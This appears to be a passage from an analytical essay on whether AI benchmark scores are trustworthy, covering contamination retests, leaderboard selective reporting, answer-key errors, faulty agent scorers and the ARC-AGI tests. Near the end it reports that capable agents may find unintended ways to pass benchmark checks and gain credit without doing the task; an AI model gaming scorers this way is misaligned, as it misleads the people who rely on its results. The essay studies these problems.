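The best-known retests date from 2024 and concern GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from any language model. They called the new set GSM1k and tested more than 60 models on both. These are some of their results, in per cent:

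| Model | GSM8k (public) | GSM1k (fresh) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |

Most of the large gaps were in small models. Microsoft's Phi models and those from the French company Mistral showed gaps at almost every size. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no gap. Even Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, so memorization explained only a small part of its score.

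A small gap doesn't prove that the training data were clean. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of an inflated score, and it seems unlikely that the company removed the test questions from the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model learns the arithmetic even if it has also seen the answers.

To make the new problems as hard as the old ones, the researchers matched the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers. They then asked people to pick out the one new problem from a set of five. People chose correctly 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In another check, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.1 from the old set and 4.4 from the new. The new problems may be slightly easier, in which case the gaps between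 models' old and new scores slightly understate how inflated the old scores are, but 14 people are too few to establish such a small difference.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used a less laborious method. They turned 100 GSM8k questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. By their count, 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on a typical set of variants. Phi-2 fell from 53.0 to 41.4 per cent and Google's Gemma2-9b from 87.0 to 79.1. OpenAI's models again fell less. GPT-4o went from 95.0 to 94.9, and o1-preview, one of the first models OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, from 96.0 to 92.7.

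These statistics are weaker than they look. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the 100 original questions as exact and asked whether its scores on the variants differed from it. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that the 100 questions are themselves a small sample. If we treat Gemma2-9b's two scores as coming from samples of 100 questions each, its 7.9-point drop is only about 1.5 standard errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under those assumptions, but they don't accept them.

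GSM-Symbolic's most famous result came from adding an irrelevant remark to each question. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis for three days, and five of them are "a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted those five from the total. With such remarks added, GPT-4o got 63.1 per cent of questions right and o1-preview got 77.4 per cent. These results showed a real weakness in the models of 2024, but they don't measure contamination, because the added remarks make the questions harder.

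### Newly set competition problems

Mathematics contests supply new problems every year, and their organisers check that the problems are original. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) retests models on each new contest within hours or days of its end. It also compares scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students with 30 problems a year.

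One year's test may be harder than the next, so the researchers used human contestants' scores to adjust for difficulty. If a model's 2025 score beat 90 per cent of that year's contestants, they predicted a 2024 score that would also have beaten 90 per cent. This works as long as the contestants are about equally good each year. Many models did better on the 2024 test than predicted, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-Preview-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, exceeded its prediction by about 40 points.

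With only thirty problems a year, the difference between two years' scores has a standard error of roughly 10 points for a model that scores around 80 per cent, so a 10-point gap for one model could easily be luck. Balunovic and colleagues ran each model four times on each problem, but repeated runs don't increase the number of problems. A comparison with HMMT, a harder and less famous contest that students at Harvard and MIT organise, gives stronger evidence. The models' gaps there were much smaller, as we would expect if the AIME papers had spread more widely through training data.

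New contest problems aren't always completely new, either. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems in a similar form, but only one from HMMT 2025. Most were easy and made little difference to the results.

The best models did very well on the 2025 contests. GPT-5 averaged 91.3 per cent over four of them. On AIME and HMMT it scored 95.0 and 88.3, where the top 1 per cent of human contestants scored 84.4 and 66.8. But GPT-5 came out months after those two contests, so its developers could have trained it on the problems. The fairest test of a newer model is a newer contest. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the platform's later growth, lists the 2026 editions of AIME, HMMT and the US olympiad among the platform's additions.

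### Memorised code

Memorization once seemed to explain almost all of models' success on programming problems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested GPT-4 on problems from the contest website Codeforces. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) recounts that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021 but none added later.

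More recent studies focus on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The model has to change a project's code so that its tests pass. The reports, code and correct fixes are on the web, and OpenAI no longer considers the benchmark a reliable measure of the best models.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, first tested what models could recall. They gave each model the identifier of a bug report and a few fragments of the description, but none of the code, then revealed more of the description round by round. On more than 65 per cent of the reports, every model produced specific details it had not yet seen. Some of these details may have come from general knowledge of the projects, since an experienced programmer can often guess which file contains a fault. But on more than 18 per cent, the models reproduced parts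 of the fix or its tests, which is hard to explain without memorisation.

They then disguised the projects. A program translated the names of files and functions as the model worked, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Chen and colleagues also reworded the bug reports, changed the order of the code and rewrote the passages around each bug, while checking that the bug was still there and everything else still worked. The share of bugs that each model fixed, in per cent, fell as follows:

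| Model | Original | Disguised | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 | 14.4 |

(They tested the Gemini model only on the 300 bugs with the clearest evidence of leaks, so its drop is probably larger than it would be on the full set.)

Changing the names caused most of the drop in scores. On one bug in Django, a widely used program for building websites, a model needed 37 steps with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and submitted the same fix both times. A programmer with years of Django experience would also slow down if someone renamed everything in it. The drops therefore include some loss of legitimate knowledge, and are better read as an upper estimate of what these models gained from remembered fixes.

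To check whether the disguise simply made the bugs harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 bugs reported after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.3 per cent) with or without the disguise. This check is useful but weak, because the disguise had reduced the model's successes on the older bugs by about a quarter, and a sample this small could miss an equivalent drop of four or five bugs. The model also took 8 per cent more steps on the disguised bugs, so the disguise did add some work.

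A retest can overstate contamination if the new questions are harder than the old ones. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8 per cent of the public bugs and 17.3 per cent of the new ones, a gap of almost 30 points, but disguising the public bugs lowered its score on them by only 11 points. Most of the remaining gap is probably due to difficulty. *BenchChecker* (2026), another study of bug-fixing benchmarks, reports that 49 of the 61 bugs that models fixed needed changes to only one file. Of 25 bugs that they failed to fix and whose fixes they had not seen, 15 required changes across several files, and none came with an explicit hint at the solution. A fresh set with more bugs of this sort would lower the score of even a model that had memorised nothing. Difficulty may also explain why OpenAI's o3-mini did worse on bugs from outside SWE-bench, a finding by Liang and colleagues that *What's in a Benchmark?*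 (2026) summarises.

### Training for the type of question

A retest can miss targeted training. Practice on contest-style problems raises a model's scores on both the public contest and next year's contest, so the gap between them stays near zero. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend tests that stay secret or change every month. Such tests protect against leaked questions, but a developer who knows what kind of question is coming can still prepare for it.

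Such training occasionally leaves a gap. Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to reproduce the text of GSM8k and found a modest correlation with inflation (0.36). Math-Shepherd was an exception, with one of the largest gaps even though it assigned the questions a fairly low probability. The researchers suspect that its synthetic training data exposed it to the correct reasoning but not the questions. They also suggest that some developers collect training data similar to a benchmark, or pick the version of a model that scores best on it.

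In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, offered targeted training as a partial explanation for why models do very well on difficult evaluations but make elementary mistakes in use. Asked to fix a bug, a model may introduce a second one, and when the user points this out, it fixes the second and brings back the first. Sutskever suggested that this is partly due to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, because researchers who want good results on launch day draw on the evaluations when choosing those tasks. This would do little harm if models generalised well, but he thinks they generalise much worse than people do.

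Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second to have the better career, and thinks today's models resemble the first.

The reply is that people acquire skills this way too, like the pupil with the old exam papers. Sutskever's first student is excellent at competitive programming. If a developer trains a model on every kind of task its customers need, those customers may not care how well it handles other tasks. The disagreement is about how far the practice carries over, which experiments can measure.

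In a small experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 arithmetic problems, each with one more clause than usual. The model became slightly better at new problems of that length but worse at problems with two extra clauses. The result supports Sutskever's view, but it comes from one small model trained briefly.

The 2025 contests tested much stronger models. On contests that require only a final answer, xAI's Grok 4 averaged 90.4 per cent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.5. The order reversed on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, where Gemini earned 13.3 points out of 42 and Grok 5.0. Both models took the same tests, so the olympiad's difficulty can't explain the reversal. Balunovic and colleagues noticed that many of Grok's first attempts gave an answer with no explanation. A model trained mainly on problems with checkable answers might well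 behave like this, although the olympiad has only six problems and xAI's training data are not public. Earlier that year, Balunovic and colleagues had also seen models treat every problem as if it needed a number, but by the olympiad the models had largely stopped doing this. Developers can evidently correct such a fault once they notice it, which helps users but doesn't show that the model now generalises better.

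How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. A model's score on a fresh mathematics contest is good evidence for the mathematics row of Hendrycks and colleagues' checklist, but little evidence of how efficiently the model learns, which is Chollet's standard.

### How much of the rise contamination could explain

In the better-matched retests, score inflation ranged from nothing to about 8 points on school arithmetic. On a famous contest it was often 10 to 20 points, and near 40 for one model. On SWE-bench Verified, disguising the tasks lowered models' scores by 6 to 14 points. These differences are large enough to reverse the order of two rival models, so a 3-point lead on an old public benchmark is weak evidence that one model is better.

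The rise in contest mathematics scores since 2024 is much larger, and contamination can't account for most of it. On HMMT 2025, models released before September 2024 scored less than 10 per cent, and GPT-5 scored 88.3 per cent. Even if GPT-5 had seen the problems and we subtracted 40 points, the worst inflation in the AIME comparison, it would still have solved nearly half. Balunovic and colleagues also report that in February 2025, when the contest problems were new, the reasoning models that did well on old contests did well on new ones too.

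The evidence for programming is thinner. Chen and colleagues did not test models from 2024, so we can't tell from their results how much of the rise in scores since then would remain if the names were changed. None of the measured gaps is for a flagship model of 2026. In the arithmetic retests the strongest models had the smallest gaps, and DeepSeek's model, the best at fixing bugs, lost the least when Chen and colleagues changed the names. It's reasonable to expect fairly small gaps for a model such as GPT-6 Astra, but this is an extrapolation, and the old benchmarks have also had more time to get into newer models' training data.

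Targeted training is a more likely explanation for the rise than contamination, because developers trained the reasoning models heavily on problems with checkable answers. If so, the models did become much better at contest mathematics, but retesting them on more contest problems can't show what else they learned.

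## Audits of leaderboards, test questions and scoring

Anyone who retests a model on fresh questions still assumes that the developer published a typical result, that the questions have right answers, and that the scorer gives credit only for doing the task. Auditors have found that each assumption can fail. Some faults raise scores and others lower them, so a long list of faults isn't in itself evidence that AI systems are weaker than they look.

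### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, has no fixed questions. A visitor types any request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Leaving out ties, a model that leads another by $d$ points should win this share of the votes between them:

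$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time, and a lead of 17 points about 52 per cent.

Visitors to LMArena keep bringing new requests, so a developer can't simply memorise the test, but it can choose which model's rating the public sees. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) drew on two million votes and found that LMArena let companies test several unreleased versions of a model under aliases and then publish the rating of only one. Between January and March 2025, they traced 27 private variants to Meta and 10 to Google, but none to an academic lab. Meta ran its tests just before releasing its Llama 4 models in April.

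This is selective reporting, which inflates the published rating even if all the variants are equally good. If $n$ variants have the same true rating $\mu$, and chance moves each measured rating by a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the highest one will on average be

$$\mu + c_n\,\sigma$$

where $c_n$ is the average maximum of $n$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. With $\sigma = 10$, the best of ten variants will come out about 15 points above its true level, and the best of 27 about 20 points above.

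Ten points of noise in a rating is realistic. As an experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice without telling LMArena. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10. Four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a company that may discard the lower of two ratings benefits from ordinary noise, so the objection doesn't answer the complaint.

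The size of the effect is less certain. Singh and colleagues also simulated private testing, and they reported a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants but only about 50 from testing 20. Testing more variants can't produce a smaller gain unless the variants differ less from one another. By the formula above, the larger gain requires a spread of about 65 points among the variants, and the smaller gain requires a spread of about 27. This mismatch supports LMArena's complaint that the simulated spread was an arbitrary choice.

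LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It correctly adds that the gain fades as new votes come in after the model's public release, but this takes a while. If a rating based on 2,000 votes is 15 points too high because of selection, another 2,000 votes free of selection would reduce the excess to about 7 or 8 points, and reducing it to 1.5 would take 18,000 new votes in all. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. In this example, about half the excess would remain when the label was removed.

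Real variants differ in quality, and LMArena argues that any lasting gain must come from a better model and that a benchmark should help companies find their best one. Singh and colleagues also tested variants that differed, using two versions of a larger model that did well on different benchmarks. The versions were rated 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so some of it is probably real. But the ratings measure only what Arena's voters prefer, and the higher-rated version may not be better at anything else.

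The two sides also disagree about whether all developers had the same chance to test privately. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer may test privately if there is capacity, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, where several of the paper's contributors work. That was two to three times as many as it tested for OpenAI or xAI. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, so both sides have an interest in the outcome. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had never tested privately before they began their experiments. Even if the policy was open to everyone, it may have mostly benefited the companies that knew how to use it.

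When the paper came out, LMArena first replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison was disappointed that LMArena did not address the paper's main point: a company can test dozens of models, publish the best and quietly drop the rest, which rewards gaming and hides useful information from the public.

### Llama 4

The reply was also awkward because, a few weeks earlier, the leaderboard had shown a high score for a model that was not publicly available.

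Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its launch announcement, which Willison reproduces, gave an Arena rating of 1417 but attributed it to an "experimental chat version", which ranked second. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version wrote longer replies than usual, with more formatting and emoticons, and that it fell to fifth when LMArena adjusted for length and formatting. LMArena then tested the version people could download, which ranked 32nd within a week of the launch.

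LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and it promised to tighten its own policies (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also published more than 2,000 of the votes. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven results elsewhere on early problems with the software that ran the models. Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist and about to leave for his own start-up, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (interview summarised by The Decoder). His account is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, because picking a different model for each test doesn't require training on any of them.

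Luck can't explain a fall from 2nd to 32nd. Voters did like the experimental version, so its rating was a fair measurement of that version, but not of the released model. The released model was also better than 32nd place might suggest. The Decoder notes that the gaps between neighbouring models were often marginal, and that the same leaderboard placed an older system from Alibaba above widely used Claude models. *Llama 4 Maverick*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks.

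When Meta published competitive benchmark results for its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, Fortune (2026) recalled the earlier manipulation and said independent experts should still confirm the new results.

A developer could go further than choosing a variant and train on what Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had received 30 per cent between them. To test the effect of such data, they trained several copies of a model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70 per cent lifted the model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on ArenaHard, a test with prompts from the site, but hardly improved its results on other tasks. LMArena answers that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the experiment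 doesn't show how human voters would judge the model. Singh and colleagues point to a correlation of 98.6 per cent between ArenaHard's rankings and Arena's. That correlation comes from models that had no special training for ArenaHard, and such training could well weaken the link. The experiment is still good evidence that training a model on Arena data can raise its scores on similar prompts without much improving its other results.

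### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath, the set of hard mathematics problems on which OpenAI reported 98 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, raises a different worry about fairness between companies, because OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create it. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published in January 2025, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems, and can see the problems and solutions except for the solutions to 50 that Epoch was holding back. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, with a FrontierMath score among the headline results. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying, and Epoch admitted that it should have told them more.

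Epoch named three safeguards. It may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, and it could use the 50 withheld solutions to check for an unfair advantage. It also had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material, according to its statement in the discussion under the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. A reader there told Epoch to get the promise in writing and offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse.

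Withholding the solutions is a better safeguard than the promise, but a limited one. OpenAI still receives the 50 questions, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them, or train on similar problems. The set is also small. If a model's underlying success rate were 40 per cent on both the 50 problems and the other 250, the difference between its two scores would have a standard error of about 7.6 points, so an advantage of 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

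Branford and Kraft (2026) go much further in *The Benchmark Trap*, treating the arrangement as gaming and writing that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". This is too strong, because they offer no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. A conflict of interest is a reason to check a result before believing it, and Epoch can do so by running its own tests. Their complaint about competition is sounder, since OpenAI could see problems that its rivals could not, and so knew more about the test even if it acted honestly. Epoch AI confirms in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* that OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark.

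Access to solutions explains less of a score as it approaches the maximum. Tier 4, the hardest part, now has 43 problems, of which 41 are private. A score of 98 per cent on those 41 means missing one. If OpenAI lacked the solutions to even a few of them, Astra must have solved all or all but one of those few without that help.

### Questions with wrong answers

Errors in a benchmark lower models' scores more often than they raise them, though people who hear that a benchmark is full of errors tend to conclude that the scores are too high. If the answer key lists 12 and the correct answer is 14, a model that works out 14 gets no credit.

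Epoch's review of FrontierMath is an unusually thorough example. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that people would check the flags. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch had found errors in 42 per cent of the problems, and since it reviewed the whole benchmark, this isn't an estimate from a sample:

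| | Before | Corrected | Removed | Now | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Only 31 of the 50 problems in FrontierMath's old Tier 4 were sound, so a perfect mathematician would have scored just 62 per cent if every error made the scorer reject a right answer. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news digest that relays Epoch's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models broadly similar, as would be expected if the flawed problems had lowered every model's score in roughly the same proportion.

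A model that gives the same wrong answer as the published key has either made the same mistake as the problem's author or seen the key. If several models did so on many problems, it would be a strong sign of contamination. A smaller risk is that a review that starts from problems flagged by AI may overlook those where the AI and the author made the same mistake. Any such problems left in the corrected set would slightly inflate models' scores.

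OpenAI reached a similar result for SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bug reports that Chen and colleagues later disguised to look for memorised fixes. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 of them, which it chose because models often failed to solve them. At least 59.4 per cent of the 138, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that reject correct repairs. These make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a programmer who repaired every bug correctly, but not in the way these tests require, would score at most about 84 per cent.

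OpenAI audited only problems that models often fail, so the 59.4 per cent applies to those, and the rate in the rest of the set is probably lower. Tests lax enough to pass a repair that doesn't work would mostly be among the problems that models solve, which OpenAI did not audit. The audit is therefore good evidence that the benchmark understated ability on some problems, but we can't tell from it whether the benchmark overstated ability on others.

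The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. When a test accepts only the original programmers' solution, a model that remembers that solution from training passes, while a model that works out an equally good alternative fails. A few extra points near the top of such a benchmark may therefore reflect memory more than skill.

### Credit without the work

Benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, are harder to score than a mathematics problem. The scorer often checks only the final state. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks that found faulty tasks in seven and faulty scoring in seven. On one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline-booking tasks. In another case, an AI judge made arithmetic mistakes.

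An idle agent can pass when a passenger asks for a change that the airline's rules forbid. The correct outcome is an unchanged booking, and a scorer that checks only the booking can't distinguish a justified refusal from inactivity. If an idle agent scores 38 per cent on such a test, an agent that scores 50 per cent is only 12 points better. But subtracting 38 points from the second agent's score would understate how well it did on the other tasks, because an agent that tries to help will wrongly change some of the bookings it should have left alone and lose some of those 38 points.

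The 38 per cent figure describes how freely this scorer gave credit. It does not measure how often capable agents seek such credit, which varies with the model, the task and the instructions. OpenAI's test of whether models go beyond an authorised target measures a related tendency, but not how often models earn undeserved benchmark points.

Scorers also withhold credit wrongly, sometimes for trivial reasons. Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes a combined index of benchmark results, at first did not accept multiple-choice answers worded "The best answer is A". According to The Decoder's report on Llama 4, when the company began to accept that wording, the index score of Scout, the smaller of the two Llama 4 models, rose from 36 to 43, while Maverick's rose from 49 to 50. A parsing rule that affects models unequally can change their ranking as well as their scores.

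Some agent benchmarks use a language model to play the customer, which also affects the results. Seshadri and colleagues, whose study Caban summarises, compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real people, simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The agents also did worse with speakers of African American English than with speakers of standard American English, which an average over simulated customers would not show.

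Caban proposes that such faults compound. If task design loses 30 per cent of the valid signal, simulation 20 and scoring 25, then at most

$$0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.42$$

of it survives. He calls this a heuristic, and it deserves some caution. The percentages in the example are illustrative, and in the benchmarks he examined he could not measure the scoring loss at all. Multiplying also treats every fault as a loss of information, when for a claim about AGI we need to know the direction. A scorer that rejects good answers and one that accepts bad answers both lose signal, but they support opposite corrections.

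Of the 55 papers on evaluating agents in Caban's survey, 26 report no measure of agreement between graders that allows for chance. Without one, high agreement can be due to chance alone. Two graders who each pass 90 per cent of answers at random will agree 82 per cent of the time. Caban picked the papers to cover known types of failure, so their results can't be used to estimate how common the problem is across the field.

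### What the tests are supposed to measure

Even a benchmark without any of these faults may lack construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well researchers guard against this. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, and searched titles and abstracts for benchmarks of language models, which left 2,189. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then read the papers and kept 445. The shares below are of those 445:

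| What the benchmark's creators did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half the definitions (47.8 per cent) were of abilities whose meaning is disputed, so only about four in ten of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept.

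Questions were often chosen for convenience, and about one benchmark in eight took all of its questions from datasets that were easy to get. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with the AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. Students take it without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a model's score may not predict how well the model would do with larger numbers.

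The figures are not exact to the decimal places given. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and covers conference papers, so it describes research practice in general more than the handful of benchmarks that companies now cite at launches.

Branford and Kraft conclude from this review that the lack of evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That doesn't follow, because a paper that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a valid test. But without that evidence, readers lack a reason to infer from "this model scores 90 per cent on a reasoning benchmark" that "this model reasons well", and claims about AGI depend on that inference. It also matters that few of the papers use statistics, because many published rankings probably contain differences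 no bigger than the one between Singh and colleagues' two copies of the same model.

### Rankings and the trend

The rise in scores over time matters more for judging whether AGI is near than which model is in first place this month. A fault distorts that rise only if its effect on scores grows or shrinks. If selective reporting inflates the best Arena rating by the same 15 points every year, the ratings are too high, but the rate at which they rise is correct.

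Selective reporting could change the slope of the trend line only if companies kept testing many more variants, and even then the gains would shrink. With 10 points of noise, going from 10 private variants to 100 adds about 10 points, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds about 7 more. If all companies did it equally, the ranking wouldn't change much, but it does change when one company tests 27 variants and another tests one, or when a company enters a special model, as Meta did. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath could also have affected the ranking, since any advantage went only to OpenAI.

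Faulty questions lower scores, and they lower strong models' scores the most. On the old Tier 4, a model that solved 5 of the 50 problems scored 10 per cent. If only the 31 sound problems had counted, it would have scored at most 16 per cent, while a model that solved all 31 would have gone from 62 to 100 per cent. Such errors can make progress seem to stall just when models are getting good. A chart that joins scores from before and after a correction will then show a jump that is partly due to the correction, but the correction alone can't produce a rise from near zero to near the maximum.

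Exploited scorers are the most serious threat to the reliability of the trend in scores, because the problem could grow as agents become more capable. A more capable agent may find unintended ways to pass a check more often than its predecessor, and its total score would rise as if it had improved at the tasks. A fixed loophole, such as credit for doing nothing, does not have this effect, because even the weakest agent could use it from the start. To distinguish real progress from exploitation, someone has to read a sample of what the agents did on the tasks they passed and publish how many passes were genuine.

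## Puzzles designed to resist preparation

Retests on fresh questions may not reveal targeted training. François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, wanted a test on which such training would help very little. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he founded with Mike Knoop, added ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The claims in September 2026 that AGI had arrived were based partly on GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

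### Grid puzzles

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The real grids can be as large as 30 by 30, with ten colours, which language models receive as digits. This small task is invented but works the same way:

```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
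input    output     input    output     input    output
33300    33300      03330    03330      33330    ?
30303    34303      03000    03000      30030
33303    33303      03330    03330      33330
00003    00003      00000    00000      00000

03030

03330
```

The 3s form walls, and any 0 they enclose becomes a 4. The second row of the answer is therefore 34430. The cup at the bottom is open at the top, so its 0s stay the same, as does everything else.

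The solver needs no language or facts, only basic ideas such as what an object is and whether something is inside or outside. Every task has its own rule, so remembering one answer doesn't help with the next, and ARC Prize keeps the tasks for its official scores secret. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but combines more steps in each task. According to ARC Prize's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need an average of about 30 seconds for a task from the first set and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2.

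A score on the puzzles is not adjusted for how much a system practised beforehand, so it measures learning only if the tasks' secrecy and novelty make preparation useless.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 short video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. The designers avoided letters, digits, familiar symbols and any resemblance to existing games.

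Anyone can play tu93, one of the 25 public games, on ARC Prize's website. A sensible way to begin is to press one key, see which shape moves, and find out where it gets stuck. The pattern on the screen turns out to be something like a maze. The player still has to discover what ends a level, what happens when they meet a guard, and how the moving patrols behave. Nine of the 13 people who tried it in ARC Prize's tests finished all nine levels.

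The other 110 games are secret. ARC Prize uses 55 of them to test commercial models and 55 for its annual competition. The secret games are harder than the public ones and mostly work on different principles. The designers also considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Testing a commercial model sends games to its developer's servers, so ARC Prize acknowledges a small risk that the 55 used for this purpose could leak.

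### Counting actions

A player who tries everything will eventually stumble on a solution to many games. The two best entries in a 2025 preview competition worked roughly like that. ARC-AGI-3 therefore scores a system on how many actions it needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. For each level that the system completes, the score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

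where $a$ is the number of actions the system took and $h$ is the human baseline, the median among the people who completed that level. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them. (The technical paper prints the cap of 1.15 inside the square, which would allow scores up to 132 per cent. *VISTA* (2026), a study that used the official scorer, gives the version above, and this agrees with the paper's own description.)

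In the paper's example, a person completes a level in 10 actions and an AI system takes 100. The ratio of human to AI actions is 0.1, and squaring it gives the system a score of 1 per cent. In practice the system would score zero, because official tests stop a system once it has used five times the human number of actions. The lowest possible score for a completed level is therefore 4 per cent.

Later levels count for more. In the paper's five-level game, the weights run from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last. Suppose that a system matches the human baseline on the first three levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

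$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 + 3 \times 1 + 4 \times 0.25 + 5 \times 0}{15} \approx 0.47$$

or 47 per cent. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 67 per cent for someone who finishes four of the five. The total is the average over all the games.

Squaring makes a slow system look much worse. A system that finished every level of every game but took three times as many actions as a human would score 11 per cent, which a reader could easily mistake for failing nine games out of ten.

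### What people score

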